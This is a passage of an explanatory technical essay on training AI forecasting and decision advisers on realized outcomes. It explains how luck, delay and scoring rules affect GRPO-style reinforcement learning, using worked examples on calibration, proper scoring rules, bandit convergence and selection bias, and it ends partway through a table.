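# Training AI advisers on realized outcomes when results are noisy and slow

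## How an AI adviser is trained on results, and where luck enters

An AI adviser is an AI model that gives forecasts or recommends actions to people making decisions, such as doctors, investors or ministers. Developers can train one on realized outcomes, meaning what happened after each piece of advice. A formula turns each outcome into a reward, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of advice that earned high rewards. This method, called outcome-based reward, has worked well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer within seconds and chance does not affect whether a given answer is right. With forecasts and decisions, sound advice can end badly, and the result may take years to arrive.

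### Good advice and good results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students the case of a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician decides to operate. If 70 is the figure for patients who survive the surgery, the operation offers 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 further years on average, against 10 without it, so the advice to operate is sound, even though 8% of the patients who follow it will die from the surgery. If the operation instead killed half of its patients, the average would fall to 7.5 years and the same advice would be bad, but half of the patients who followed it would still survive and be grateful for it.

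Suppose a training program gives a reward of 1 if a patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, and compares one patient who got the good advice with another who got the bad. Both patients survive in 46% of such comparisons and both die in 4%, so the two pieces of advice get the same reward half the time. The bad advice gets the higher reward in another 4%, and the good advice gets it in only the remaining 46%.

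Replacing the formula with a human judge does not keep luck out of the grade if the judge knows how the decision turned out. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), students in Baron and Hershey's experiment rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds they were given were the same. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a wider gap, with average ratings of 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died.

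Results carry some information about decisions. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be a clue that the decision maker knew of a danger and ignored it. Results can also correct a belief about the odds, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck shows how many are red. This correction requires a sequence of similar decisions, not just one, and training on outcomes depends on such sequences.

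### The training loop

A language model that gets the same question ten times will usually give ten somewhat different answers, because it draws each word at random from probabilities that its internal parameters determine. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters so that some answers become more likely. A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* by Shao and colleagues (2024). For each question, the training program samples a group of answers from the current model and scores each one with a reward. It then works out each answer's advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than the average of its group. The standard form also divides by the spread of the group's rewards:

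advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally the program changes the parameters a little, so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Then it takes the next batch of questions. If all the answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

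*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) ran this loop on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. The reward came from comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests, with a further part for correct formatting. The model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Shao and colleagues also tried a process-based reward, which depends on how the model reached its answer. They used a separate model to score each step of the working.

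### Rewarding a probability or an action

Developers can reward an AI adviser based on the probability it states or the result of the action it recommends. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) rewarded the stated probability. Their model read yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and news headlines from before a cut-off date, then gave the probability of a yes. The reward was the negative Brier score.

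The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The main alternative is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not. Higher is better, and the best possible score is zero, though some authors add a minus sign and treat the score as a penalty. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). The two scores differ most for confident mistakes. A forecast of 90% for something that does not happen gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of −2.3. At 99% the scores are 0.98 and −4.6, and at 100%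 they are 1 and minus infinity.

Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted this property because weather forecasters were, in his words, "playing the system" by reporting whatever would score well instead of what they thought. His original formula in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern score.

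A reward for actions might be the profit on a trade or the number of years a patient lived after treatment. Unlike a score for forecasts, it depends on the size of the stakes as well as the accuracy of the judgement, and the result of the rejected option often stays unknown. Anyone can score a forecast of rain whether or not people took umbrellas, but nobody can observe how long a bypass patient would have lived without surgery. A forecaster can also be less accurate than the market and still make a profit. The best model of Turtel and colleagues was less accurate than Polymarket's own prices, with an average Brier score of 0.190 against 0.151, yet simulated bets on its forecasts against those prices made money. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that the M6 forecasting competition also showed a difference between predictive skill and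 profitable decisions.

### One outcome, several answers

A small calculation shows how luck affects training even when the reward is a proper score. Suppose a bill has a 65% chance of passing, given all the evidence anyone could have, and the model's four sampled answers put the chance at 55%, 65%, 75% and 95%. The table gives each answer's advantage when the reward is the negative Brier score. The advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, a step that Turtel and colleagues found can encourage overconfidence.

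| Stated probability | Advantage if the bill passes | Advantage if the bill fails | Average over many such bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | −0.105 | +0.245 | +0.0175 |
| 65% | −0.025 | +0.125 | +0.0275 |
| 75% | +0.035 | −0.015 | +0.0175 |
| 95% | +0.095 | −0.355 | −0.0625 |

Of the four answers, 65% is correct and has the highest average score over many bills, but it never scores highest on a single bill. If the bill passes, training reinforces the overconfident 95% answer most and makes the correct one less likely, and if the bill fails, it reinforces the underconfident 55% answer most. The correct answer comes out ahead only when the model sees enough bills for luck to average out.

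### Calibration and irreducible chance

A forecaster is well calibrated when its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events to which it gave a 70% chance take place. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an analyst sorts the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities, finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, counting large groups for more:

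ECE = sum over groups of (forecasts in group / all forecasts) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

If 80 of 100 forecasts were at 70% and came true 60% of the time, and the other 20 were at 90% and came true 90% of the time, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, explains that weighting each group by its share of the forecasts keeps small groups from distorting the figure. The ECE also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used intervals of equal width, whereas Turtel and colleagues used ten groups with equal numbers of forecasts, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable.

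Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In an example of Brier's, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have had perfect calibration and a score of 0.42 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The forecasts in the example, which separated the wet occasions from the dry ones, scored 0.19.

No forecaster can bring the expected score down to zero where chance plays a part. For the bill with a 65% chance, a forecast of exactly 65% has an expected Brier score of 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. This remainder comes from aleatoric uncertainty, the irreducible chance that no information available at the time could remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the forecaster's own ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) stress in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the distinction between the two depends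 on what information one assumes. The result of a vote may be close to a coin toss for a newspaper reader but nearly certain for a party official who has counted the likely votes.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the common definition of ignorance as whatever more data would remove. Some ignorance remains after any number of further cases of the same kind but disappears with one observation from another source. For example, an adviser model that sees only headlines may train on another ten thousand questions without learning what headlines leave out.

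### What makes a domain hard

Luck averages out less in domains where each question produces only one outcome, results take a long time to arrive, and there are few comparable cases.

GRPO samples many answers to each question but scores them all against the same outcome. Sampling 64 answers to the question about the bill, instead of the four in the table, would make the group average steadier but would not reduce the luck in the vote. Comparable cases matter because luck averages out only over a large number of events, and what a model learns from one event helps with the next only if the two have something in common. Delay adds a practical problem, because if a recommendation takes five years to play out, the developer will probably have replaced the model before the reward arrives. Training on past questions avoids the wait, but the model may already have read the answers in its training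 text.

Weather is one of the easier cases. The US National Weather Service issues about 1.5 million forecasts and 50,000 warnings a year. A forecast of rain can be checked within hours or days, and many similar days will follow.

Presidential elections in the United States come every four years. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, considered a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time and a pundit who flips a coin. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. The fifty states add less evidence than one would expect, because the same polling error or national swing affects many of them at once. If every pair of states has correlation ρ, the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy after T elections in N states is

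σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

where σ² is the variance for a single state. Adding states shrinks only the left-hand term. With ρ at 0.5, fifty states are worth about two independent contests.

Berry (2024) disagrees in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, arguing that various statistical methods can evaluate election forecasts in reasonable time. The time needed depends largely on how small a difference one wants to detect. In a simulation by Grimmer and colleagues that used Brier scores, a forecaster who correctly gave the winner an 89% chance needed 28 years to reliably beat the coin-flipper, but 2,588 years to reliably beat a rival who said 85%. Training requires detecting small differences like the latter, since the sampled answers to one question are often only a few points apart.

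Company strategy is harder still. A firm decides only once whether to buy a particular rival. The result emerges over years and also depends on interest rates, competitors and the skill of the managers who carried out the plan. No one can observe how the same firm would have done without the purchase.

With national policy, the delay can last decades, there are fewer countries than companies, and people may not agree on what the result was. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1964 prediction that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. A forecast that a reform will strengthen the economy is ambiguous in the same way, and no formula can turn it into a reward until somebody defines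 what counts as a stronger economy.

A model that trains on results from the harder domains may get better at weighing evidence. It may also just get bolder, because an extreme answer can earn the largest reward on any single result if luck moves the result in its direction. Which of these happens, and what does it depend on?

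## Theory: when rewarding results favours risky advice

Training on results does not push an adviser toward risk if it maximizes the average reward over many independent cases, because good and bad luck cancel out. Theorists study this in the bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses among a few options and receives a reward that depends partly on chance. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, write the goal of training in this problem as

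J = sum over options of (probability of choosing the option × its average reward)

The formula has no term for how much the rewards vary, so it assigns the same value to a steady option and a volatile one with the same average.

### Why luck cancels

GRPO is a policy gradient method. In the simplest method of this kind, the learner keeps a preference score for each option and chooses options with higher scores more often. A positive reward raises the score of the option that earned it and lowers the others. With two options, the score of the better one changes on each trial by an average of

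learning rate × p × (1 − p) × gap

where the learning rate sets the size of the steps, p is the current probability of choosing the better option, and the gap is the difference between the two average rewards.

Suppose a safe adviser always earns 1 and a risky one earns rewards that average 0 with a standard deviation of 5. If the learner picks each of them half the time, the safe adviser's score rises by an average of 0.25 times the learning rate per trial. Chance typically moves the score about seven times as far on any one trial. But the average rise adds up in proportion to the number of trials, while the effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number. If the probabilities stayed at one half, the accumulated rise would exceed the typical effect of chance after about 50 trials.

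Mei, Dai and colleagues prove in *Small steps no more* (2025) that this learner will, with probability 1, settle on the option with the highest average reward, whatever constant learning rate it uses. The proof assumes that rewards stay within fixed limits, that no two options have exactly the same average, and that the trials never end. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove the same for a continuous-time version with normally distributed noise. They also bound the reward that the learner loses along the way, provided that the learning rate is below

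2 × gap / (number of options × variance of the rewards)

For a choice between the safe adviser and 20 risky ones, this limit is 2/(21 × 25), or 0.0038. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5, it would be 0.095. The learner therefore has to take smaller steps when results are noisier, but the noise does not change which option it eventually settles on.

A learner that maximizes average reward is indifferent to risk, so it will prefer a gamble that averages 1.01 with a standard deviation of 500 to a certain gain of 1. If clients could not survive the losses, the developer has to build that into the reward, for example by making the penalty for bankruptcy much larger than the money lost.

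### Picking the best of many records

The proofs cover a learner that keeps collecting results. Developers also make one-off choices, such as which saved version of a model to use, by comparing how each option did on the questions resolved so far.

Suppose a developer tests the safe adviser alongside 20 risky ones and keeps whichever has the highest average reward. The risky advisers' rewards are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. After one case, a risky adviser is ahead of the safe one if it earned more than 1, which is 0.2 standard deviations above its mean. The probability that it falls short is 0.579, and the probability that all 20 do is 0.579²⁰, or about 0.00002, so a risky adviser almost certainly leads.

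After 100 cases, the standard deviation of each adviser's average has shrunk to 5/√100 = 0.5, so a risky adviser leads only if its observed average is at least two standard deviations above its true average. Each risky adviser falls short with a probability of 0.977. The probability that all 20 fall short is about 0.63, so the developer still has about a 37% chance of picking a risky adviser.

| Cases | Standard deviation of each average | Chance that a given risky adviser beats the safe one | Chance that at least one of 20 does |
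|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 42% | 99.998% |
| 25 | 1 | 16% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 37% |
| 225 | 0.33 | 0.13% | 2.7% |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.06% |

The winner's record also exaggerates its quality. After one case, the best of the 20 risky advisers has earned 9.3 on average, although its true average is 0. Smith and Winkler (2006) gave this effect its name in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst estimates each with an error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 options, the disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

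Real differences between the options reduce the expected disappointment, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. In that case, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. A developer who trains a model to imitate only its most successful runs makes the same kind of selection.

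Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each record with a prior, meaning an estimate made beforehand of how good such options usually are. The noisier the record, the more weight the prior gets. If advisers' true averages usually lie around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for a risky adviser after n cases is

observed average × 1 / (1 + 25/n)

After one case the multiplier is 1/26, so a risky adviser would have to earn more than 26 to overtake the safe one, whose record contains no noise. After 100 cases the multiplier is 0.8, which reduces the chance that any of the 20 risky advisers overtakes the safe one from 37% to 12%. If all the options were equally noisy and had the same prior, the adjustment would lower expectations without changing the ranking.

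The drawback of the adjustment is that a risky adviser who really is good takes longer to identify. After 25 cases, one with a true average of 2 would have an 84% chance of being ahead of the safe adviser without the adjustment, but only a 50% chance with it. The developer also needs a prior, and one reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it is not obvious which to use. The method may tolerate some error in the prior. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version removed more bias than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when the data departed substantially from its assumptions.

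### Prizes for rank

A forecaster who wants to beat a rival has a reason to exaggerate even under a proper scoring rule. If a bill has a 65% chance of passing and the rival says 65%, a forecaster who says 66% will score better if the bill passes, and so has a 65% chance of winning. The exaggeration worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01², or 0.0001. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their score and their rank, and found that they should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than they believe. People who use the forecasts can correct for this exaggeration, but they have to estimate how much the forecasters care about winning.

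Standard GRPO similarly compares a model's own answers with one another. Suppose half of the sampled answers give the bill a 65% chance and half give it 95%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. Before the division by the standard deviation, the 95% answers have an advantage of +0.06 if the bill passes and −0.24 if it fails. Their average advantage is 0.65 × 0.06 − 0.35 × 0.24 = −0.045, so training moves the model away from them, as it should. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.06 if the bill passes and 0.24 if it fails, so dividing by it turns the advantages into +1 and −1, and the average becomes 0.65 − 0.35 = +0.30. Training now reinforces the overconfident answer because it gets the higher reward more often, which fits the overconfidence that Turtel and colleagues associated with this step.

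The division can also hide large losses. Suppose half of the answers recommend a safe action that earns 1, and the other half recommend a risky action that earns 2 in 95% of cases and loses 50 in the rest. The risky action's average reward is −0.6, but its average advantage after the division is +0.9.

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, designed a competition that keeps honest reporting optimal. Each forecaster receives their own score minus the average score of the others. Since forecasters cannot change the others' scores, they do best by maximizing their own. GRPO has the same property if it doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, because subtracting the group's average differs from subtracting the average of the other answers only by a constant factor. Without the division, however, questions with large differences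 in reward dominate the training.

Even when every contestant is honest, a poor forecaster can win a large contest. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, scored with a form of the Brier score. The typical error in a contestant's probabilities ranged from zero for the best to 30 percentage points for the worst. In head-to-head comparisons, the better forecaster usually won, and a contestant with errors of 10 points beat one with errors of 15 points 78% of the time. But the winner of the full tournament was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best forecasters never won.

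Aldous explains this with 100 questions whose true probabilities are all 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a total score of 25, where lower is better. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random scores 26 on average, but has around a 15% chance of scoring below 25. With five such contestants, it is more likely than not that at least one beats the perfect forecaster.

The paradox weakened when Aldous made all the contestants less accurate, so that no group of near-perfect forecasters shared almost the same score. The simulations also assumed that contestants make independent errors. But people with the same evidence tend to err in the same direction, and answers sampled from one model probably do too, which leaves fewer lucky guesses to choose from.

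Some competitions need a single winner. Aldous points to work by Witkowski and colleagues on scoring schemes that keep honesty optimal even for contestants who care only about winning. A lottery can do this if a better score buys a proportionally better chance:

chance of winning = (1 + others' average Brier score − own Brier score) / number of contestants

Forecasters maximize this chance by minimizing their expected Brier score, which means reporting honestly. But the lottery barely rewards skill. In Aldous's tournament, the perfect forecaster has an average Brier score of about 0.17 and the whole field about 0.20, so the perfect forecaster's chance is 1.03/300 instead of 1/300. Organizers can hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most, but it then takes a very large number of questions for differences in skill to show.

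### Rewards that leave out losses

With enough cases, even the choice among 21 advisers is correct. More data does not help if the reward counts gains and ignores losses, because the average reward then favours risk. Hedge fund managers commonly receive a share of their clients' profits without paying a share of the losses. With a 20% share, the safe adviser, whose gains average 1 per case, earns a fee of 0.2 per case. A risky adviser whose results have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 has average gains of 2.0 per case when losses count as zero. Its fee averages 0.4, twice the safe adviser's, although its advice is worse. A training program that sets all negative rewards to zero creates the same incentive.

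Foster and Young (2008), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, show that under any fee that doesn't penalize underperformance, unskilled managers can imitate a skilled manager's returns and earn at least as much per dollar of expected returns as the most skilled managers. For example, a manager can take a bet each year that gains 10% with probability 10/11 and otherwise loses everything. The expected return is zero, but the manager has a 62% chance of reporting 10% gains five years in a row.

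Paying bonuses later or taking them back after a loss does not solve the problem. Foster and Young prove in *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. They find that even outright penalties leave the unskilled with a sizable share of the fees. Investors need to see the managers' positions and strategies, which takes time and requires the managers to disclose them. For an AI adviser, the counterpart is a process-based reward.

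A developer has an advantage over an investor because an AI model cannot turn down a contract with harsh penalties. The reward can therefore count every loss in full, as long as the loss appears in the data. Suppose an adviser has a 1-in-200 chance of losing 500 in each case and otherwise earns 2. Its true average is about −0.5 per case. However, a sample of 100 cases has a 61% chance of containing no such loss. The record would then show a gain of 2 in every case, so a correction based on the noise in the record would have no effect.

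It would take about 1,500 cases without a disaster to be 95% confident that this adviser is better than the safe one. If those cases all come from the same calm decade, they are not independent, and even 1,500 may be too few. Developers can add simulated disasters or old crises to the training data, but someone then has to decide how often they should occur, and how much risk the adviser recommends will depend on that estimate.

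### Lucky starts

Luck can also have a lasting effect if early rewards determine which options the learner goes on to try. Chung and colleagues showed this with two options that always gave rewards of 1 and 0, so the only luck was in which option the learner happened to try first. They used natural policy gradient, a faster variant of the simple method, and set the baseline at −1, so that even a reward of 0 counted as better than expected. Trying either option therefore made the learner more likely to try it again. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the share of runs that got stuck on the worse option rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased.

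Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, explain when a learner can get stuck on a bad option. Suppose it keeps choosing the same bad option, and the probability of choosing anything else falls over successive trials to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of never trying another option in 100 trials is about 1%, and it approaches zero with more trials. If the probability instead falls to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the chance of never trying another option never drops below about 29%. The simple policy gradient behaves like the first case and natural policy gradient like the second. The researchers prove that, without outside information about which option is best, a learner of this kind cannot have both fast progress and certainty of reaching the best option.

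This matters for AI advisers because natural policy gradient is the prototype for PPO, the widely used method that GRPO modifies. However, GRPO uses a group average as its baseline, which is safer than −1 because it estimates the learner's current expected reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) shows that natural policy gradient does reach the best option when the baseline is that expected reward, because the updates are less aggressive.

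Noise in the rewards themselves causes a milder problem. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, considers two good options that are nearly equal and many poor ones. While the learner is discarding the poor options, it also "picks a winner" from the good two at random, unless the learning rate is about as small as the square of the gap between them (on the order of 0.01 for a gap of 0.1). The learner will eventually correct a wrong choice, but this may take longer than any realistic training run. In Lattimore's example both good options are equally noisy, so the random choice doesn't favour a riskier option, and a wrong choice loses only the small gap between them in each case.

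Smaller steps reduce the danger of lock-in but make training slower. A companion paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026), suggests starting with small steps and enlarging them once the best option is safely ahead. However, the learner cannot tell when that has happened because it does not know which option is best. Chung and colleagues discuss a bonus for keeping the choice of options varied, but this also prevents the learner from ever settling fully on the best one.

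Mei and colleagues propose training several times and keeping the best run. If 22% of runs get stuck, three runs will all get stuck only about 1% of the time. Their proof assumes rewards without noise, which make the best run easy to recognize. With noisy rewards, the developer again risks choosing a run that was merely lucky.

### When bad luck makes a learner too cautious

Bad luck can have the opposite effect. Suppose the risky option is better, yielding 2 on average with a standard deviation of 5, while the safe option always yields 1. A learner that tries the risky option once and gives it up if it yields less than 1 will abandon it 42% of the time. It then never discovers its mistake, because it gets no more results from that option. If the first result is too good instead, the learner keeps choosing the option and discovers its true value.

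Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that sat on a hot stove and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. They argue that people and organizations may avoid risk because of how they learn, even if they don't dislike risk. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the effect persists even if a bad result only makes the learner try the option less often. Denrell cites good support from experiments with individuals and a study that used the effect to explain risk-taking by company executives. Online reviews show a related pattern, because people avoid products with bad reviews and therefore don't write the reviews that would correct them.

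Training can therefore lead to too much risk or too little, depending partly on which results the learner sees. The hot stove effect occurs only when the results of rejected options stay unknown, so it is more likely to affect advisers that recommend actions than those that only give forecasts.

A learner is less likely to wrongly reject the risky option if it tries it more times before deciding. With 100 tries, it does so only 2.3% of the time. Chung and colleagues prove that continuing to try every option also prevents lock-in, even with noisy rewards, provided that the probability of trying each option shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of the number of trials. After 10,000 trials, one over the square root is still 1%. In a simulation this uses only computing time, but in a hospital it would mean giving some patients a treatment that the adviser believes is worse.

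### How many cases are enough

For a choice between a safe adviser and several risky ones, a rough rule for the number of cases that a developer needs is

2 × ln(number of risky advisers) × variance of their rewards / gap²

For the 20 risky advisers this gives about 150 cases, which lowers the chance of picking one of them to around 13%. With 1,000 risky advisers it gives about 345, so the number of cases grows fairly slowly as candidates are added. It grows much faster as the difference in quality shrinks. If the safe adviser were better by 0.1 instead of 1, the number for 20 risky advisers would rise from 150 to 15,000.

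To use the rule, a developer has to measure the noise, the typical gap between answers and the number of independent cases. The theory also simplifies how the model learns. Bandit learners keep a separate score for each option, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every question, so a lucky result on one question also changes its answers to others. This could help luck average out across thousands of questions, or it could turn a few lucky results into a general tendency to give bold advice. The proofs do not show which happens, but experiments with known odds can test it.

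## Theory: what scoring rules and calibration guarantee

When an adviser states probabilities, the developer can choose the formula that turns outcomes into rewards. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts earn the best average reward, so exaggerated forecasts can earn more only by chance. How long they can keep doing so depends on how large the exaggeration is and how rare the event is.

### Why honesty pays on average

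Suppose an event has probability q and the forecaster says p. The Brier score will be (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), the part of the expected score due to chance. The other term is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so any forecast other than q worsens the expected score.

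The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). As p increases, this changes at the rate

(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

which is positive while p is below q and negative once p is above it. The expected score therefore peaks at p = q. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, the proof requires p to lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the logarithm of zero is not finite.

In both proofs, q can also be the forecaster's belief. A proper score gives an ignorant forecaster a reason to report its belief honestly, but that belief may still be wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the score, and a training algorithm can undo it.

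One reasonable-looking reward, the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, is not proper. A forecaster who believes an event has probability q and reports p expects a reward of qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). When q is above 50%, this rises with p, so the best forecast is always 100%. Another reward gives a point whenever the forecast was on the right side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes this rule as proper but not strictly proper, meaning that the honest forecast is among the best but others do equally well. A forecaster who believes 70% expects the same score from saying 51% or 99%.

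International earthquake forecasting experiments have used an improper score. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) examined it in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. It is a gambling-style score, so each forecast's reward depends on the other forecasts. If the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1% and the score compares each forecast with a reference of 0.4%, a forecast of zero has a better expected score than the correct forecast.

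### Single questions favour the bolder forecast

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and one adviser says 70% while a bolder one says 90%.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens (70%) | Brier score if it does not (30%) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The bolder adviser scores better by 0.08 on 70% of questions and worse by 0.32 on the other 30%. The honest adviser therefore leads by an average of 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04 per question.

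To find how many questions it takes for this lead to show, one needs the variance of the difference in scores. Serafini and colleagues give it as q(1 − q) times the square of the distance between the two possible differences. Here they are 0.32 and −0.08, which are 0.40 apart, so the standard deviation is √0.21 × 0.40 = 0.183. After n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.183/√n. The lead of 0.04 equals two standard errors when

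n = (2 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 84

By then the honest adviser has about a 98% chance of being ahead. After only 10 questions, it is ahead 62% of the time and tied 23% of the time.

For the Brier score, the calculation simplifies to

n = 16q(1 − q) / (p − q)²

so halving the error makes it four times as hard to detect. If the bolder adviser said 75% instead of 90%, it would still win 70% of single questions, but 1,344 questions would be necessary to expose it. The log score needs about 65 questions to expose the 90% forecast and about 1,300 for the 75% one. All these figures assume independent questions.

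### Rare disasters

The imbalance is more extreme when the event is rare. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of ending in disaster. An honest adviser reports 1%, and a reckless one reports 0.1%. The reckless adviser scores better whenever disaster doesn't happen, which is 99% of the time. The table shows the calculations for both scores, counting the honest adviser's lead as positive.

| | Brier score | Log score |
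|---|---|---|
| Lead if there is no disaster (99%) | −0.000099 | −0.00905 |
| Lead if there is a disaster (1%) | +0.0179 | +2.303 |
| Average lead per question | +0.000081 | +0.0141 |
| Standard deviation of the lead | 0.00179 | 0.230 |
| Questions until the average lead equals two standard errors | about 2,000 | about 1,070 |

The log score separates the two advisers sooner because it depends on the ratio between their forecasts, and 1% is ten times 0.1%. Under the log score, one disaster cancels the reckless adviser's gains from about 250 questions where no disaster occurred, compared with about 180 under the Brier score.

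These numbers assume that the average lead is normally distributed. That is a rough approximation here because a sample of 1,070 questions contains about 11 disasters on average, and one or two more or fewer make a large difference. After 2,000 questions under the Brier score, the approximation gives the reckless adviser a 2.3% chance of still being ahead, while an exact calculation gives about 1.3%.

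The approximation can mislead much more if a developer estimates the standard error from a short record. A set of 100 questions has a 37% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the estimated standard error is zero, as it was for the adviser with rare large losses.

Serafini and colleagues avoid this problem by using exact binomial confidence intervals, which let them conclude that there is not yet enough data to choose between forecasts. In one example, one forecast gives each of 10,000 regions a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and another gives each a third of that chance. Under the Brier score, their method selects the higher forecast only if more than 12 regions have an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than two do. If the higher forecast is correct, about 10 regions will have an earthquake, and the chance of more than 12 is only about 21%.

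The Brier and log scores also treat a forecast of zero differently. When the true chance is 1%, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 2%, but its expected log score is minus infinity. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the log score may be the right choice for alarm systems, where overconfidence could lead to deaths.

### Calibration and resolution

The Brier score measures two things at once, and training can improve either. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, separate them by grouping together all the forecasts that state the same probability. Within each group, the average squared error is the variance of the outcomes plus the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Averaged over all the groups, this gives

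Brier score = calibration error + average variance within groups

The calibration error resembles the ECE but uses squared gaps. The variance within groups can be split further. It equals the variance of all the outcomes taken together, minus the variance of the frequencies between groups. Statisticians call this last quantity resolution, and it is large when the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones. If f is the overall frequency of the event, then

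Brier score = calibration error + f(1 − f) − resolution

Foster and Hart give the example of a place where it rains every other day, so f(1 − f) is 0.25.

| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

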